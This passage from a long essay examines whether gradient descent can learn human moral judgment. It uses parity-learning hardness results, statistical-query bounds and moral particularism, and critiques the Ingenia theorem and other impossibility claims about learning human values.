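−1 + 2[z]₊ − 4[z − 1]₊ + 4[z − 2]₊

equals 1 when z is odd and −1 when z is even. It uses three hidden units, and a fourth can supply the constant −1. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, show that |S| + 1 units in one hidden layer are enough for any S, where |S| is the number of features in it. Transformers can compute parity too, but Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that they need at least two layers.

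Few examples are necessary. With ε and δ at 0.05, the finite-class formula gives about 337, and linear algebra can manage with far fewer. Let s₁ be 1 if feature 1 is in S and 0 if not, and so on for the other features. Each ruling is then an equation, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are only three features. The judge forbids an act with features 1 and 2, permits one with features 2 and 3, and permits one with all three:

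s₁ + s₂ = 1
s₂ + s₃ = 0
s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Comparing the first and last equations gives s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 1 and s₁ = 0. S therefore consists of features 2 and 3. With 20 features, it takes fewer than 22 random rulings on average to leave only one solution. A computer can find it instantly by Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of removing one unknown at a time.

This works only if every ruling is correct. If the judge sometimes makes mistakes, some equations are false, and elimination spreads their errors to the rest. Zhao mentions an algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman that works despite such noise, but its running time grows faster than any polynomial.

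### Why the gradient barely depends on the rule

Gradient descent does not solve equations. It averages over examples, and for parity the average contains almost no information about S. Write y for the verdict, with 1 for forbidden and −1 for permitted, and f for the network's output. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient with respect to one weight w is

average of f · ∂f/∂w − average of y · ∂f/∂w

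Only the second average depends on the judge's verdicts. It measures how well they match ∂f/∂w, which is how much the output in each case would change if w increased.

Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all cases, so they are uncorrelated. Parseval's identity then implies that if we square the second average for each of the 2^d parity rules on d features and add up the results, we get the average of (∂f/∂w)². If that is 1, the second average typically has a size of about 1/√(2^d), which is about 0.001 for 20 features and 10^−15 for 100. Distinguishing a signal this small from random variation takes on the order of 2^d examples. That is about a million for 20 features, as many as there are cases, and far more than anyone could collect for 100.

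*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves more generally that, for any large collection of uncorrelated targets, the gradient's sensitivity to which target is the true one shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of targets.

Training can be difficult even when no local minimum traps it. Furman and colleagues studied a tree-shaped network that can compute the parity of all n inputs, and proved that it has no bad local minima of the relevant kind. But from a point where the network has half learned the rule, every downhill path is flat to order n/2, so the loss falls roughly as the (n/2)th power of the distance moved, or more slowly. With 20 inputs, a move of 0.1 would lower the loss by about one ten-billionth.

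### Statistical queries

The usual way to turn this into a theorem is the statistical query model, introduced by the computer scientist Michael Kearns. An algorithm in this model can query averages over all cases, such as how often the judge forbids acts that cause harm, but not individual examples. Each answer is accurate only to within some tolerance τ. Gradient descent on large batches of examples roughly fits this model, because each gradient is an average.

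Suppose the answer to every query is the average that coin-flip verdicts would produce. For a query with values between −1 and 1, Parseval's identity implies that this answer is off by more than τ for at most 1/τ² parity rules, so the query eliminates at most that many. Eliminating nearly all the rules therefore takes at least about τ² × 2^d queries. With τ = 0.001 and 100 features, that is more than 10^24. With 20 features, it is about one, so the bound is no obstacle for the judge's apprentice. But as the number of features grows, a learner needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance.

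Shoshani and Shamir point out two weaknesses of such bounds. First, the bounds assume that errors in the answers are as unhelpful as possible, while the noise in real training is random. Second, the bounds are worst-case, showing only that for every algorithm some parity is hard. For example, an algorithm that always outputs the parity of all 20 features learns that parity without asking anything. The bounds therefore cannot explain why ordinary networks fail on one fixed parity. They are equally weak evidence about human values, which are also one particular target and may not be a hard one.

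### A theorem about one fixed parity

Shoshani and Shamir proved a result that applies to any fixed parity of sufficient size. Their network has one hidden layer of n units, and its weights start at random values from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with standard deviation σ. The loss is linear, meaning that it is minus the average of the output times the correct verdict. A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0, and one that computes the parity has a loss of −1. In each of T steps, training follows the exact gradient over all cases, with learning rate η, and adds Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation σ. If d is at least 30 and

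|S| ≥ 72 × the larger of ln(6ndσ) and ln(5ndσ²(T + 1))

then the final loss is within e^(−|S|/18) of zero, with probability at least

1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2) × e^(−|S|/18)

So unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in |S|, training achieves practically nothing.

The main step in the proof concerns a hidden unit with random Gaussian weights. The average squared correlation between the parity and whether the unit is switched on is less than 6e^(−|S|/4), which is below 10^−10 when S contains 100 features. The gradient is therefore close to zero for almost all weights, and the noise overwhelms it. The gradient is large for a few special settings, such as equal weights on exactly the features in S, but weights that change at random are very unlikely to reach them.

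The constants in the theorem are very loose. With 1,000 hidden units, 1,000 steps, σ = 0.1 and every feature in S, its condition holds only with about 1,300 features or more. In experiments, training fails at much smaller sizes. In *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, Nye and Saxe (2018) wrote weights by hand for a deep network that computes parity exactly, added random noise to them and then trained the network. Training recovered the solution when the noise was small but failed when it was larger, with similar results for 16, 32, 64 and 128 inputs. For 32 inputs, training used 100,000 batches of 1,000 examples each. Nye and Saxe also tried training only the weights that are nonzero in the solution, which leaves far fewer to find, but training still failed from typical random starting values.

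The theorem also doesn't cover most of the networks and losses people use. For squared error, Shoshani and Shamir have a similar result only for a single unit. They conjecture that parity is hard for gradient methods on a very broad class of networks, but describing that class is an open problem.

### How much depends on the starting weights

Whether training succeeds can depend on the starting weights. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) studies the parity of all d inputs, each written as 1 or −1. Gradient descent on a two-layer network learns this parity perfectly in a polynomial number of steps if the hidden weights start as random choices of 1 and −1, but does no better than guessing if they start as Gaussian random numbers.

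Training can learn parity from starting weights of 1 and −1 because each hidden unit's sum already determines the answer, so training only has to combine the units. The sum, w·x, equals d minus twice the number of places where w and x differ. Whether the number of differences is odd or even gives the parity of x, up to a sign that depends only on w. Gaussian weights don't have this property. In experiments with 50 inputs, training still succeeded after a small random disturbance of the starting weights but failed after a larger one. It also failed when the starting weights were chosen at random from −2, −1, 1 and 2.

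*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) takes this much further by proving that if any algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time, then so can a polynomial-size network trained by stochastic gradient descent, using one example per step. Abbe and Sandon design the network and its starting weights so that the training steps carry out the other algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. The same design works for every target function in the class, but it relies on using one example at a time. They also prove that with large batches and a modest amount of noise, no polynomial-size network can learn parities in a polynomial number of steps, whatever its starting weights.

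A pessimist who claims that gradient descent cannot learn parity therefore has to specify the network, the starting weights and the batch size. But the universality theorem gives optimists little practical help, because nobody trains networks built in this contrived way. Pretraining is more relevant, because a pretrained language model begins fine-tuning with weights that are far from random, and hardness proofs for random starting weights do not directly apply to it. A model that can run programs could also find S by elimination, without changing its weights.

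### Parities of a few features

Ordinary networks can learn parity if S is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of two, three or four features out of 10, 20 or 30. For every combination they tried, two-layer networks somewhat wider than necessary reached 100 percent accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs, at one or more of the learning rates tested. Small transformers did too if the batches were large enough.

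The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, where n is the total number of features and k is the number in S. This is close to the best that statistical query methods can do, since they need on the order of n^k queries. For four features out of 30, n^k is 810,000, although about 20 examples contain enough information to identify S.

For most of each run the error typically stayed near 50 percent, and then it suddenly dropped to zero. In a million runs, none succeeded unusually early, as we would expect some to if training were a random search. Barak and colleagues show that the gradient slightly favors the right features from the beginning, so the network improves steadily long before its accuracy rises. A flat accuracy curve therefore doesn't prove that training has failed.

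### Targets that are too deep

Deep networks can easily represent some functions that require too much depth for gradient descent to learn. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves, under certain technical assumptions, that gradient descent on a deep network cannot learn a target function unless a three-layer network can approximate it at least slightly better than a trivial guess. At ordinary starting weights, each component of the gradient varies smoothly with the input, so a shallow network can approximate it. If no shallow network's output correlates with the target, every component is close to zero and training barely changes the weights.

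A small deep network can exactly represent the chain of "tents" described earlier, but gradient descent cannot learn such functions as the number of peaks grows. Weak approximation is necessary for learning but not sufficient, because a network with one hidden layer can compute parity exactly, yet gradient descent cannot learn parity in reasonable time.

Moral judgment easily meets this condition. A crude score that adds points for harm and broken promises and subtracts some for consent would predict people's verdicts better than chance. Gradient descent therefore has a signal to start from, although what the score misses may still be hard to learn.

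### Problems that are hard for every method

Other hardness results do not depend on gradient descent. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1992) that it is hard even to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples. No method can do this in polynomial time for every set of examples unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. But the result concerns the hardest sets of examples and a tiny network of fixed size. Kawaguchi and Huang's theorem shows that fitting the examples becomes easy with enough extra units.

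Cryptography provides a stronger result. A cipher with a secret key can be a small circuit whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, so a method that could learn the circuit from examples would break the cipher. Danhofer and colleagues restate a 1986 theorem by Oded Goldreich and colleagues based on this idea. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no polynomial-time method can learn every function computable by circuits of a certain polynomial size. Even parities of a few features may be hard for every method to learn when some labels are wrong, and several ciphers rely on that difficulty. Again, the 1986 theorem is about the hardest functions in a huge class, and Danhofer and colleagues list many useful subclasses that are easy to learn.

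### Intermediate steps and the right examples

Parity is much easier to learn if the learner sees intermediate steps. Someone can work out the parity of 20 features by starting with "even" and switching the answer each time another feature in S is present. Each step depends only on the current answer and one more feature. If the examples include the answer after every step, the learner has 20 easy problems instead of one hard one. Danhofer and colleagues extend this to any function that a computer can work out in polynomial time. Such a function can be broken into small functions of a few variables each, and a learner can learn it if there are training examples for every small function.

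Showing a learner part of a solution can greatly reduce the number of samples it needs. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that learning a parity of k out of d features takes on the order of d^(k−1) samples in the statistical query model. If a partly worked solution reveals the contribution of one of three features, only a parity of two remains. With 1,000 features, this reduces the number of samples needed from about a million to about a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

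Sometimes the target function itself provides the steps for learning it. In a "staircase" function such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a network can detect x₁ alone, then use it to find x₁x₂, and so on. Danhofer and colleagues cite a proof that a specialized network trained one layer at a time can learn such functions in polynomial time.

A curriculum that begins with easy cases can have a similar effect. Suppose S has five features, and each feature is present in only 10 percent of the training cases instead of half. Most acts have none of the features in S or just one, so the judge usually forbids an act that has a given feature in S. Each feature in S has a correlation of about 0.26 with the verdict, and the other features still have none, so a learner can find S by checking features one at a time. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks learn parities efficiently under favorable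 assumptions about the inputs. The hardness results above assume that every combination of features is equally common, which is not true of the situations people face.

Hard cases can make training worse. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to decide which points in a graph are connected. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs of the same kind but nearly always failed on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points. They did not fail for lack of expressivity, because Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle paths of up to 3^L links. Two layers are therefore enough for nine links, the longest path in these chains.

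The models failed on the chains because some of the training graphs had paths too long for them to trace, so gradient descent favored the shortcut of predicting that two points are connected if both have many links. When the researchers left out those graphs, the same kind of model succeeded on the chains. In further tests on simplified transformers, a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm, but models trained only on graphs well below it could not handle longer paths. By analogy, a model whose moral training set is full of dilemmas it cannot work through might learn to guess from superficial features, even in cases it could have judged properly.

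Some compositions that look very hard can be learned without such help. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) used a graph with many separate paths leading out from one center. Their models memorized each link and then had to predict the first step on the path to a given endpoint. Working backward from the endpoint takes up to ten lookups in a row. Learning this without intermediate steps should take time exponential in the number of lookups, because a chain with one wrong lookup is no more accurate than a chain with every lookup wrong.

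Yet on some graphs, which had as many as 50,000 points, the models predicted the right first step with up to 100 percent accuracy, even for endpoints whose paths they had not seen in training. While memorizing the links, the models had formed similar internal representations for points on the same path, which reduced the series of lookups to a single comparison. When the researchers froze the representations at the start, the models failed. The argument that the task was hard depended on the models storing the links as a lookup table. Similar arguments about moral reasoning may also depend on a representation that a network would not use.

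### Hand-written weights and trained weights

In their comparison of hand-written and trained weights, described earlier, Saldyt and Kambhampati also measured how far training fell short. On graphs larger than those in training, trained networks averaged about 95 percent on breadth-first search but only 12 percent on depth-first search. On graphs of the sizes used in training, they scored about 99 percent on both, so testing only those sizes would have missed the difference.

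The trained networks had seen a record of the algorithm's state after each step, but these records did not help in this experiment. Networks trained without them had slightly higher average scores, at about 99 percent for breadth-first search and 16 percent for depth-first search. Networks trained with them predicted only the early steps well, so providing intermediate steps doesn't guarantee that a network will use them as intended. Further training also sometimes moved hand-written weights away from the correct solution, depending on the order of the examples.

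### Is moral judgment like parity?

Parity is an extreme case of a dependence on context that some philosophers find in morality. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues that a consideration can count in favor of an act in one situation and against it, or not at all, in another. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but Dancy holds that I have no reason at all to do so if I discover that you stole it from a library. He calls this view holism about reasons and concludes that morality does not depend on general principles.

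Holism alone does not make moral judgment hard to learn. It requires only that some considerations change their force in some situations, whereas in a parity rule, changing any relevant feature reverses the verdict in every case, and no smaller group of features helps predict the verdict. Even if one feature always reversed the effect of another, the result would be a parity of two features, which networks learn easily.

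Researchers could measure how close moral judgment comes to parity. Kozachinskiy and colleagues use average sensitivity, which is the number of features whose change would alter the verdict, averaged over all cases. It is 20 for the parity of all the judge's features and 1 for a rule that depends on a single feature. To estimate it for people, researchers could change one feature at a time in written cases and count how often the verdicts change. If the average were 2, a standard theorem implies that parities of at most three features would account for at least half of the rule, measured by squared correlation. With 20 features, only 1,351 of the 1,048,576 parities are that small. Transformers' bias toward functions that are insensitive to single inputs would then help. This calculation assumes that all combinations of features are equally common, so it is only a rough guide to real cases.

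In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that morality must have a learnable pattern. People learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which they could not do if right acts had nothing in common for them to pick up on. There must therefore be a pattern in the nonmoral features of right acts, even if nobody can state it. If this is correct, morality is also unlikely to be a large parity, since people could hardly learn one from a list of verdicts.

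Particularists can reply that people learn a skill. Someone who understands how considerations affect one another can judge a new case without finding a feature that all right acts share. Dancy also allows that some considerations count one way by default, unless something interferes, which gives a beginner somewhere to start. An optimist about AI can accept this reply, because neural networks often learn to sort cases by patterns that nobody can state.

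John McDowell, another philosopher, made a point that is more troubling for optimists. An outsider may see nothing in common among the acts that a moral term covers, while people who share the concerns behind the term easily extend it to new cases. Those concerns would then work like the key to a cipher. Children might learn morality quickly because they already have much of the key, and a network that starts without it might take far longer. So people's ability to learn moral terms shows that some learner can do it, but not that gradient descent can do it in reasonable time.

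The study by Kilov and colleagues described earlier gives more direct evidence for ordinary cases, since none of the language models did worse than ordinary people on published moral vignettes. Gradient descent has therefore found a reasonable approximation to human judgment on cases like those, which would be very surprising if the target resembled a large parity. It is harder to tell whether less familiar cases depend on interactions among many features that the easy cases do not reveal.

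People also rarely learn morality from verdicts alone. A parent who tells a child to give back a toy usually adds a reason, such as that the other child was still playing with it. These reasons partly record the intermediate steps, and pretraining text is full of them. A pessimist who compares morality to parity would have to argue that the reasons leave out the steps that matter, or that networks don't use them, just as they didn't use the records of graph algorithms. Researchers could test this by training one model on verdicts alone and another on the same verdicts with reasons, then comparing their errors on unfamiliar cases as training continues.

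## Checking a proof that human-like cognition cannot be learned

Theorems about parity don't establish how hard human behavior is to learn, because nobody supposes that people compute large parities when they talk, plan or judge one another. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that no present or future method can learn human-like behavior from examples of human behavior without an astronomical amount of time or data. They extend the conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and problem-solving, so it would presumably cover moral judgment as well. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who tries to build a human-like AI by machine learning.

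### The engineer's task

Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as needed from a source D. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behavior that a person might show in it. B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in s. A behavior picked at random from B has probability |B_s|/|B| of being in B_s, which is the chance level.

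The problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most K bits whose output A(s) satisfies

Pr[ A(s) is in B_s ] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The engineer's method needs to find such a program only with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

This is a very low standard. Suppose that n is 100 and that 10 of 1,000 possible behaviors are human in each situation, so the chance level is 1 percent. With δ = 1/n and ε = 1/n², the engineer succeeds if one training run in a hundred produces a program that acts like a person in 1.01 percent of situations. This makes the theorem a strong claim, because any AI that resembled people more closely would also meet the standard.

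### The reduction

The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also provide a fast method for a problem known to be hard. "Fast" here means in polynomial time. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source supplies pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y has one, and one of two cases is guaranteed to hold:

1. Some fast program of at most k bits gives the right y every time.
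2. No program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With n = 100 and c = 0.9, the margin in case 2 is about 10^−19, so every program of the allowed size does practically no better than guessing. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that deciding which case holds is NP-hard. Most experts believe that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices.

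Now suppose that someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human behavior in it, and set K equal to k. With two possible behaviors, one of them right, the chance level is 1/2.
2. Run the learning method on examples from the source to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh examples.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
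5. Answer "case 1" if that program clearly beats 1/2, and "case 2" if not.

In case 1 a perfect program of the allowed size exists, so each run must succeed with probability at least δ(n). If δ(n) is 0.01, then 300 runs have about a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If ε(n) is also 0.01, a successful program is right at least 51 percent of the time, and 250,000 fresh examples per program are enough to tell that from guessing. In case 2 no run can produce a program that noticeably beats chance, because none exists. The numbers of runs and tests grow polynomially with n, so the procedure is fast if the learning method is. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance fast, and since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, AI-by-Learning can't have one either.

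The reduction works, but its first step is worth re-examining because the learning method receives whatever pairs the hard problem supplies, and those pairs are not records of human behavior.

### One distribution or all of them

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, mainly objects that the proof does not restrict D to human behavior. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI with human-like or human-level cognition.) In the informal argument, D is the distribution of human situations and behaviors, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from, and the appendix requires a learning method that works "regardless of the distribution". The reduction therefore does not rule out a method that learns well from human behavior but fails on the strange distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance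 hard.

When D can be any distribution, AI-by-Learning is the general problem of learning fast-to-compute functions from examples. That this problem is intractable means that some of these functions are unlearnable, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s. But human behavior is far from arbitrary. For example, nearly all the moves in a record of human chess are legal, and this alone excludes most of the distributions that the proof allows.

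Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human-like behavior" with "correct ImageNet labels" throughout. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. The mathematics stays the same after the replacement, so the proof would also show that ImageNet classification is intractable. Guerzhoy accepts that image recognition in general remains unsolved, but the same kind of replacement works for deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is trivially easy to learn. Since the proof applies equally well to brightness, it cannot depend on anything special about human cognition.

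A hard family of problems can contain easy members. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, the problem is to decide whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, such as "A or not B or C". SAT is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP. But if no clause has more than two variables, the problem is called 2-SAT and a computer can solve it quickly. The clause "A or B" then means that if either variable is false, the other must be true. The computer follows these chains of implications, and the list is unsatisfiable only if, for some variable, setting it to true forces it to be false and setting it to false forces it to be true. Showing that a particular list is hard therefore takes more than pointing out that it is an instance of SAT. Similarly, someone who claims that human behavior is hard to learn has to show that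 it is one of the hard distributions.

Applying the theorem to a single distribution raises another problem. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that cognition is a form of computation, so some program produces human behavior. As with a single parity, a "learner" could ignore its data and print that program. Nobody knows how to write this learner, but because it exists, it cannot be true that every possible learner fails on one fixed target. A theorem about one target has to specify the learner, as Shoshani and Shamir did for a fixed parity.

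### What the low bar implies

The low bar also makes the theorem easy to refute if we read it as a claim about people. Suppose a person might say "I don't know" in 5 percent of situations. In the example with a chance level of 1 percent, a program that always answers "I don't know" clears the bar without learning anything. It still clears the bar for longer situations, as long as the answer stays about as common. Human behavior would be unlearnable by this standard only if it were so irregular that no fast method could find even a habit like this one.

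Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless conclude that existing AI systems fail the theorem's low standard. They write that however much AI improves, it will be wrong "in exponentially many situations". That can be true of an excellent system that performs far better than chance. There are 2^n situations of n bits, so a program that is right in 99.9 percent of them is still wrong in 2^n/1,000, which grows exponentially with n.

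### The size limit

A remark by Hirahara suggests another problem. In the hard cases of the theorem, Gaussian elimination quickly finds a rule that fits the examples, which is a parity of some of the bits. The hard part is deciding whether a program of at most k bits can express the rule.

Hirahara's two cases can be hard to tell apart only if the limit on program length, k bits, is at most about the length of the description of a single situation, n bits. Writing down a parity rule takes about n bits, one for each input, to record whether that input counts. If k were comfortably larger than n, running elimination and testing the result would tell the cases apart. In case 1, elimination finds a parity rule that predicts well. In case 2, no parity rule predicts well, because no program of at most k bits does. For a situation described in 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the limit could therefore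 be at most about a kilobyte. Language models have billions of weights, so a limit that small is hardly relevant to them.

This is an inference from Hirahara's remark, and Guerzhoy's objection does not depend on it. Van Rooij and colleagues could also answer it with the cryptographic results described earlier, which apply even to learners that may use much larger programs. But those results need a stronger assumption, and they too concern the hardest functions in a huge class. Hirahara explains that there is a fundamental obstacle to proving NP-hardness for learners with no size limit.

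### What the engineer is given

Van Rooij and colleagues grant Dr. Ingenia many advantages that real engineers lack. The data contain no errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias. The engineer may use any method, including ones nobody has invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. The proof also allows all the candidate programs to be fast, so the difficulty does not come from human thought being slow to compute. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task must be at least as hard, which would make their theorem a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI.

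That would follow if every change to the real task made it easier. Guerzhoy points out that requiring a method that works on every distribution may make the task harder. A student with unlimited time and perfect textbooks may still fail to learn every possible code, and we could not infer from that failure whether the student could learn French.

The restriction to distributions that a fast program can sample from helps their case more. A theorem about distributions that no feasible process could generate would be easy to dismiss, since human brains are feasible processes. Van Rooij has treated the restriction as significant. But the restriction allows sources that produce strings no person would write, so it does not connect the hard distributions to human ones.

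Part of van Rooij and colleagues' argument is sound without the theorem. Some AI companies have described human-level AI as inevitable, and van Rooij and colleagues reply that inevitability would require a procedure that provably finds such an AI in a realistic amount of time. Nobody has proved that such a procedure exists, and Guerzhoy agrees that inevitability is unproven. Engineers can still have good evidence, without a proof, that a method will work, as they did when they trained networks on ImageNet.

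Van Rooij and colleagues also point out that AI systems often look human-like in casual tests and then fail stricter ones. They say the theorem predicts this pattern. Ordinary imperfect training predicts it too, so it is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

Van Rooij and Guest restated the conclusion in June 2026 in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article for psychologists considering using AI systems in place of human participants. They call such systems decoys and write that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. They add that existing computational models of abilities such as reasoning and planning either handle only narrow inputs or are intractable. This separate argument is weaker evidence about learning. If people reason with limited resources, a feasible process for doing so exists even though no scientist has written it down, and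 training has often found programs that nobody could write by hand. The restatement relies on the 2024 theorem and offers no new reason to think that human behavior is among the hard distributions.

### Trying to repair the proof

A repaired proof would have to start from a mathematical description of human behavior, or at least of some property that makes that behavior hard to learn. It would also need an exact definition of "human-like". Someone might try to show that human behavior is almost arbitrary, which Guerzhoy thinks would be a very interesting result, but the 2024 paper does not show this.

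Another possible repair relies on the fact that people can follow instructions. A patient person can encrypt a message by hand or compute a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which the original text is very hard to recover. Records of human behavior could therefore include the outputs of procedures that no fast learner can work out from examples.

Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary procedures in their heads, because working memory is small. They would usually need pen and paper. If the data include what they write down along the way, the learning problem may become much easier, just as parity does when a learner sees the running answer. Without those written steps, the problem may become unnatural. The extreme case is text encrypted with a one-time pad, a random secret key as long as the message. No learner can predict the encrypted text without the pad, but neither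 could another person, so this failure does not make an AI less human-like.

The procedures people carry out may also be mostly familiar. If the training data already contains a program for each of them, a learner can use that program instead of reconstructing it from inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody has a program for human behavior in general, but people have already written code for hard-to-invert procedures.

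Even if this repair worked, it would prove much less than the original claim. The success criterion is an average over situations, so if encryption by hand made up one situation in a million, a program could fail in every such situation and still be very human-like. The repair could rule out a perfect imitation of people, but it could rule out programs that do slightly better than chance only if nearly all human behavior were like encryption.

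A proof about human behavior would also have to account for inductive bias. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, a learner can still be well suited to one kind of target. Convolutional networks learned ImageNet partly because they apply the same small filter across a whole image, which suits photographs, where a pattern such as an edge can appear anywhere. Guerzhoy allows that we may never discover a similarly helpful bias for human cognition, but nobody has shown that doing so is mathematically impossible.

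A later paper, Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is an intractable problem, then either NP-hard problems have fast solutions or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions than to accept such an event.

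The argument works against the sweeping claim that no feasible physical process can produce human-level language. It is weaker against the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not have to match a given record of behavior and could have produced another talking species with quite different habits and values. An engineer who wants an AI to learn human values has a more specific target.

### Hardness claims about values

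The 2026 paper sorts arguments against language models by the supposed obstacle. Some critics argue that human-level language is not computable or would take too long to compute, others that a model cannot represent it, and others that a model cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data. Another group denies that language is a computational process. Guerzhoy finds that many of these arguments are about learning, even when they sound like claims about what is possible in principle. The paper also separates definite claims, which need a proof, from claims that something may be the case. Both distinctions are useful for arguments about whether AI can learn human values.

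Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that people will be unable to control advanced AI, has suggested that human values may be computationally unlearnable. On this view, values contradict one another, and learning them may be NP-hard. This conjecture does not identify a family of learning problems that someone could prove hard. The point about contradictions has some merit, because if people disagree about the same case, no rule fits every verdict and the learner must look for the one that fits best. Even for simple weighted sums, finding the best fit to contradictory verdicts is NP-hard in the worst case. But the difficulty depends partly on how we define the target, since a network can instead predict what share of the group would permit the act.

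The philosopher Jakob Stenseke studies a different question in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2024). He analyzes problems from three traditions in ethics, which judge acts by their outcomes, by rules and duties, or by the character they express. Most of these problems are intractable in some form. For example, a relief agency may want to choose the projects that save the most lives within a fixed budget. Finding the best combination is NP-hard in general, and 50 possible projects give about 10^15 combinations.

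Results like these concern how hard it is to decide well, not how hard it is to learn to decide as people do. The agency's aim fits in one sentence, and a learner could pick it up from a few examples or be told it. Carrying it out perfectly is hard, and people don't manage it either. They might rank the projects by lives saved per dollar and fund them in that order until the money runs out, and a network that imitates them only has to learn this shortcut. Parity, by contrast, is easy to compute but hard to learn from verdicts.

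Stenseke's results are a problem for anyone who promises an AI that always does what a demanding moral theory requires. Under standard assumptions, no network of practical size can represent the perfect answers to the problems such a theory poses as those problems grow. The results don't count against learning human judgment, because people have to judge with limited resources too.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims more broadly that several mathematical barriers make it impossible to build AI that is both safe and highly capable. One of them is that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete. A single counterexample proves that a policy is unsafe, but proving that it is safe can require ruling out every possible counterexample. This is again a worst-case result, about a checker that must handle any policy, and developers may be able to favor systems that are easier to check. Verification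 also differs from learning. Training could produce a safe system whose safety nobody can prove, which would be a serious problem for people deciding whether to use it, but would not mean that training had failed.

The paper also argues that safe policies have measure zero, meaning that they take up none of the volume in the space of possible policies. This need not stop training. In the one-weight network from the first section, only w = 3 gives exactly the right output, and a single point takes up none of the number line, but gradient descent can get arbitrarily close to 3. If small errors are acceptable, the acceptable weights form an interval with a length greater than zero. Even a tiny target is a problem mainly for a learner that picks at random. The judge's single-feature rules are a minute share of all possible rules, yet they are among the easiest to learn. The measure-zero argument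 is more worrying if safety leaves no room for error, but then the paper needs to show why a policy very close to a safe one would be dangerous.

### Questions for a hardness proof

The first question about any such proof is which distribution it covers. A quick test is to replace "human values" with something easy to learn, such as the brightness of a picture, and see whether any step fails. If every step still holds, the proof does not depend on any fact about values.

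It also matters which learner the proof covers. A theorem about gradient descent from random starting weights may not apply to a pretrained model, and one about programs shorter than a kilobyte does not apply to a large network. If the proof covers every learner, it must be about a family of targets, and its author has to explain why human values are among the targets that are hard to learn.

The success criterion should match the intended use. A proof that no learner can be right in every case has little bearing on a model that only has to predict a majority's verdict 95 percent of the time, but it may matter a good deal for a system that will act on its own in situations where one mistake would be catastrophic.

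The last question is whether the proof concerns the worst case or the case at hand. A worst-case theorem can still be useful if someone measures how close the real case comes to the worst one. For example, a researcher might prove that a certain pretrained network, trained on at most a million verdicts, cannot predict more than 60 percent of new verdicts correctly when the average sensitivity of the target is above 10. Surveys could then estimate the average sensitivity of people's moral verdicts. If the estimate were 15, the theorem would be strong evidence that the network could not learn those verdicts from that many examples, but the theorem would not apply if the estimate were 2.

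## Finding out which answers training prefers

When several rules fit all the training examples, a network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Researchers have measured this bias in small networks and, less directly, in language models.

### Ways to measure a preference

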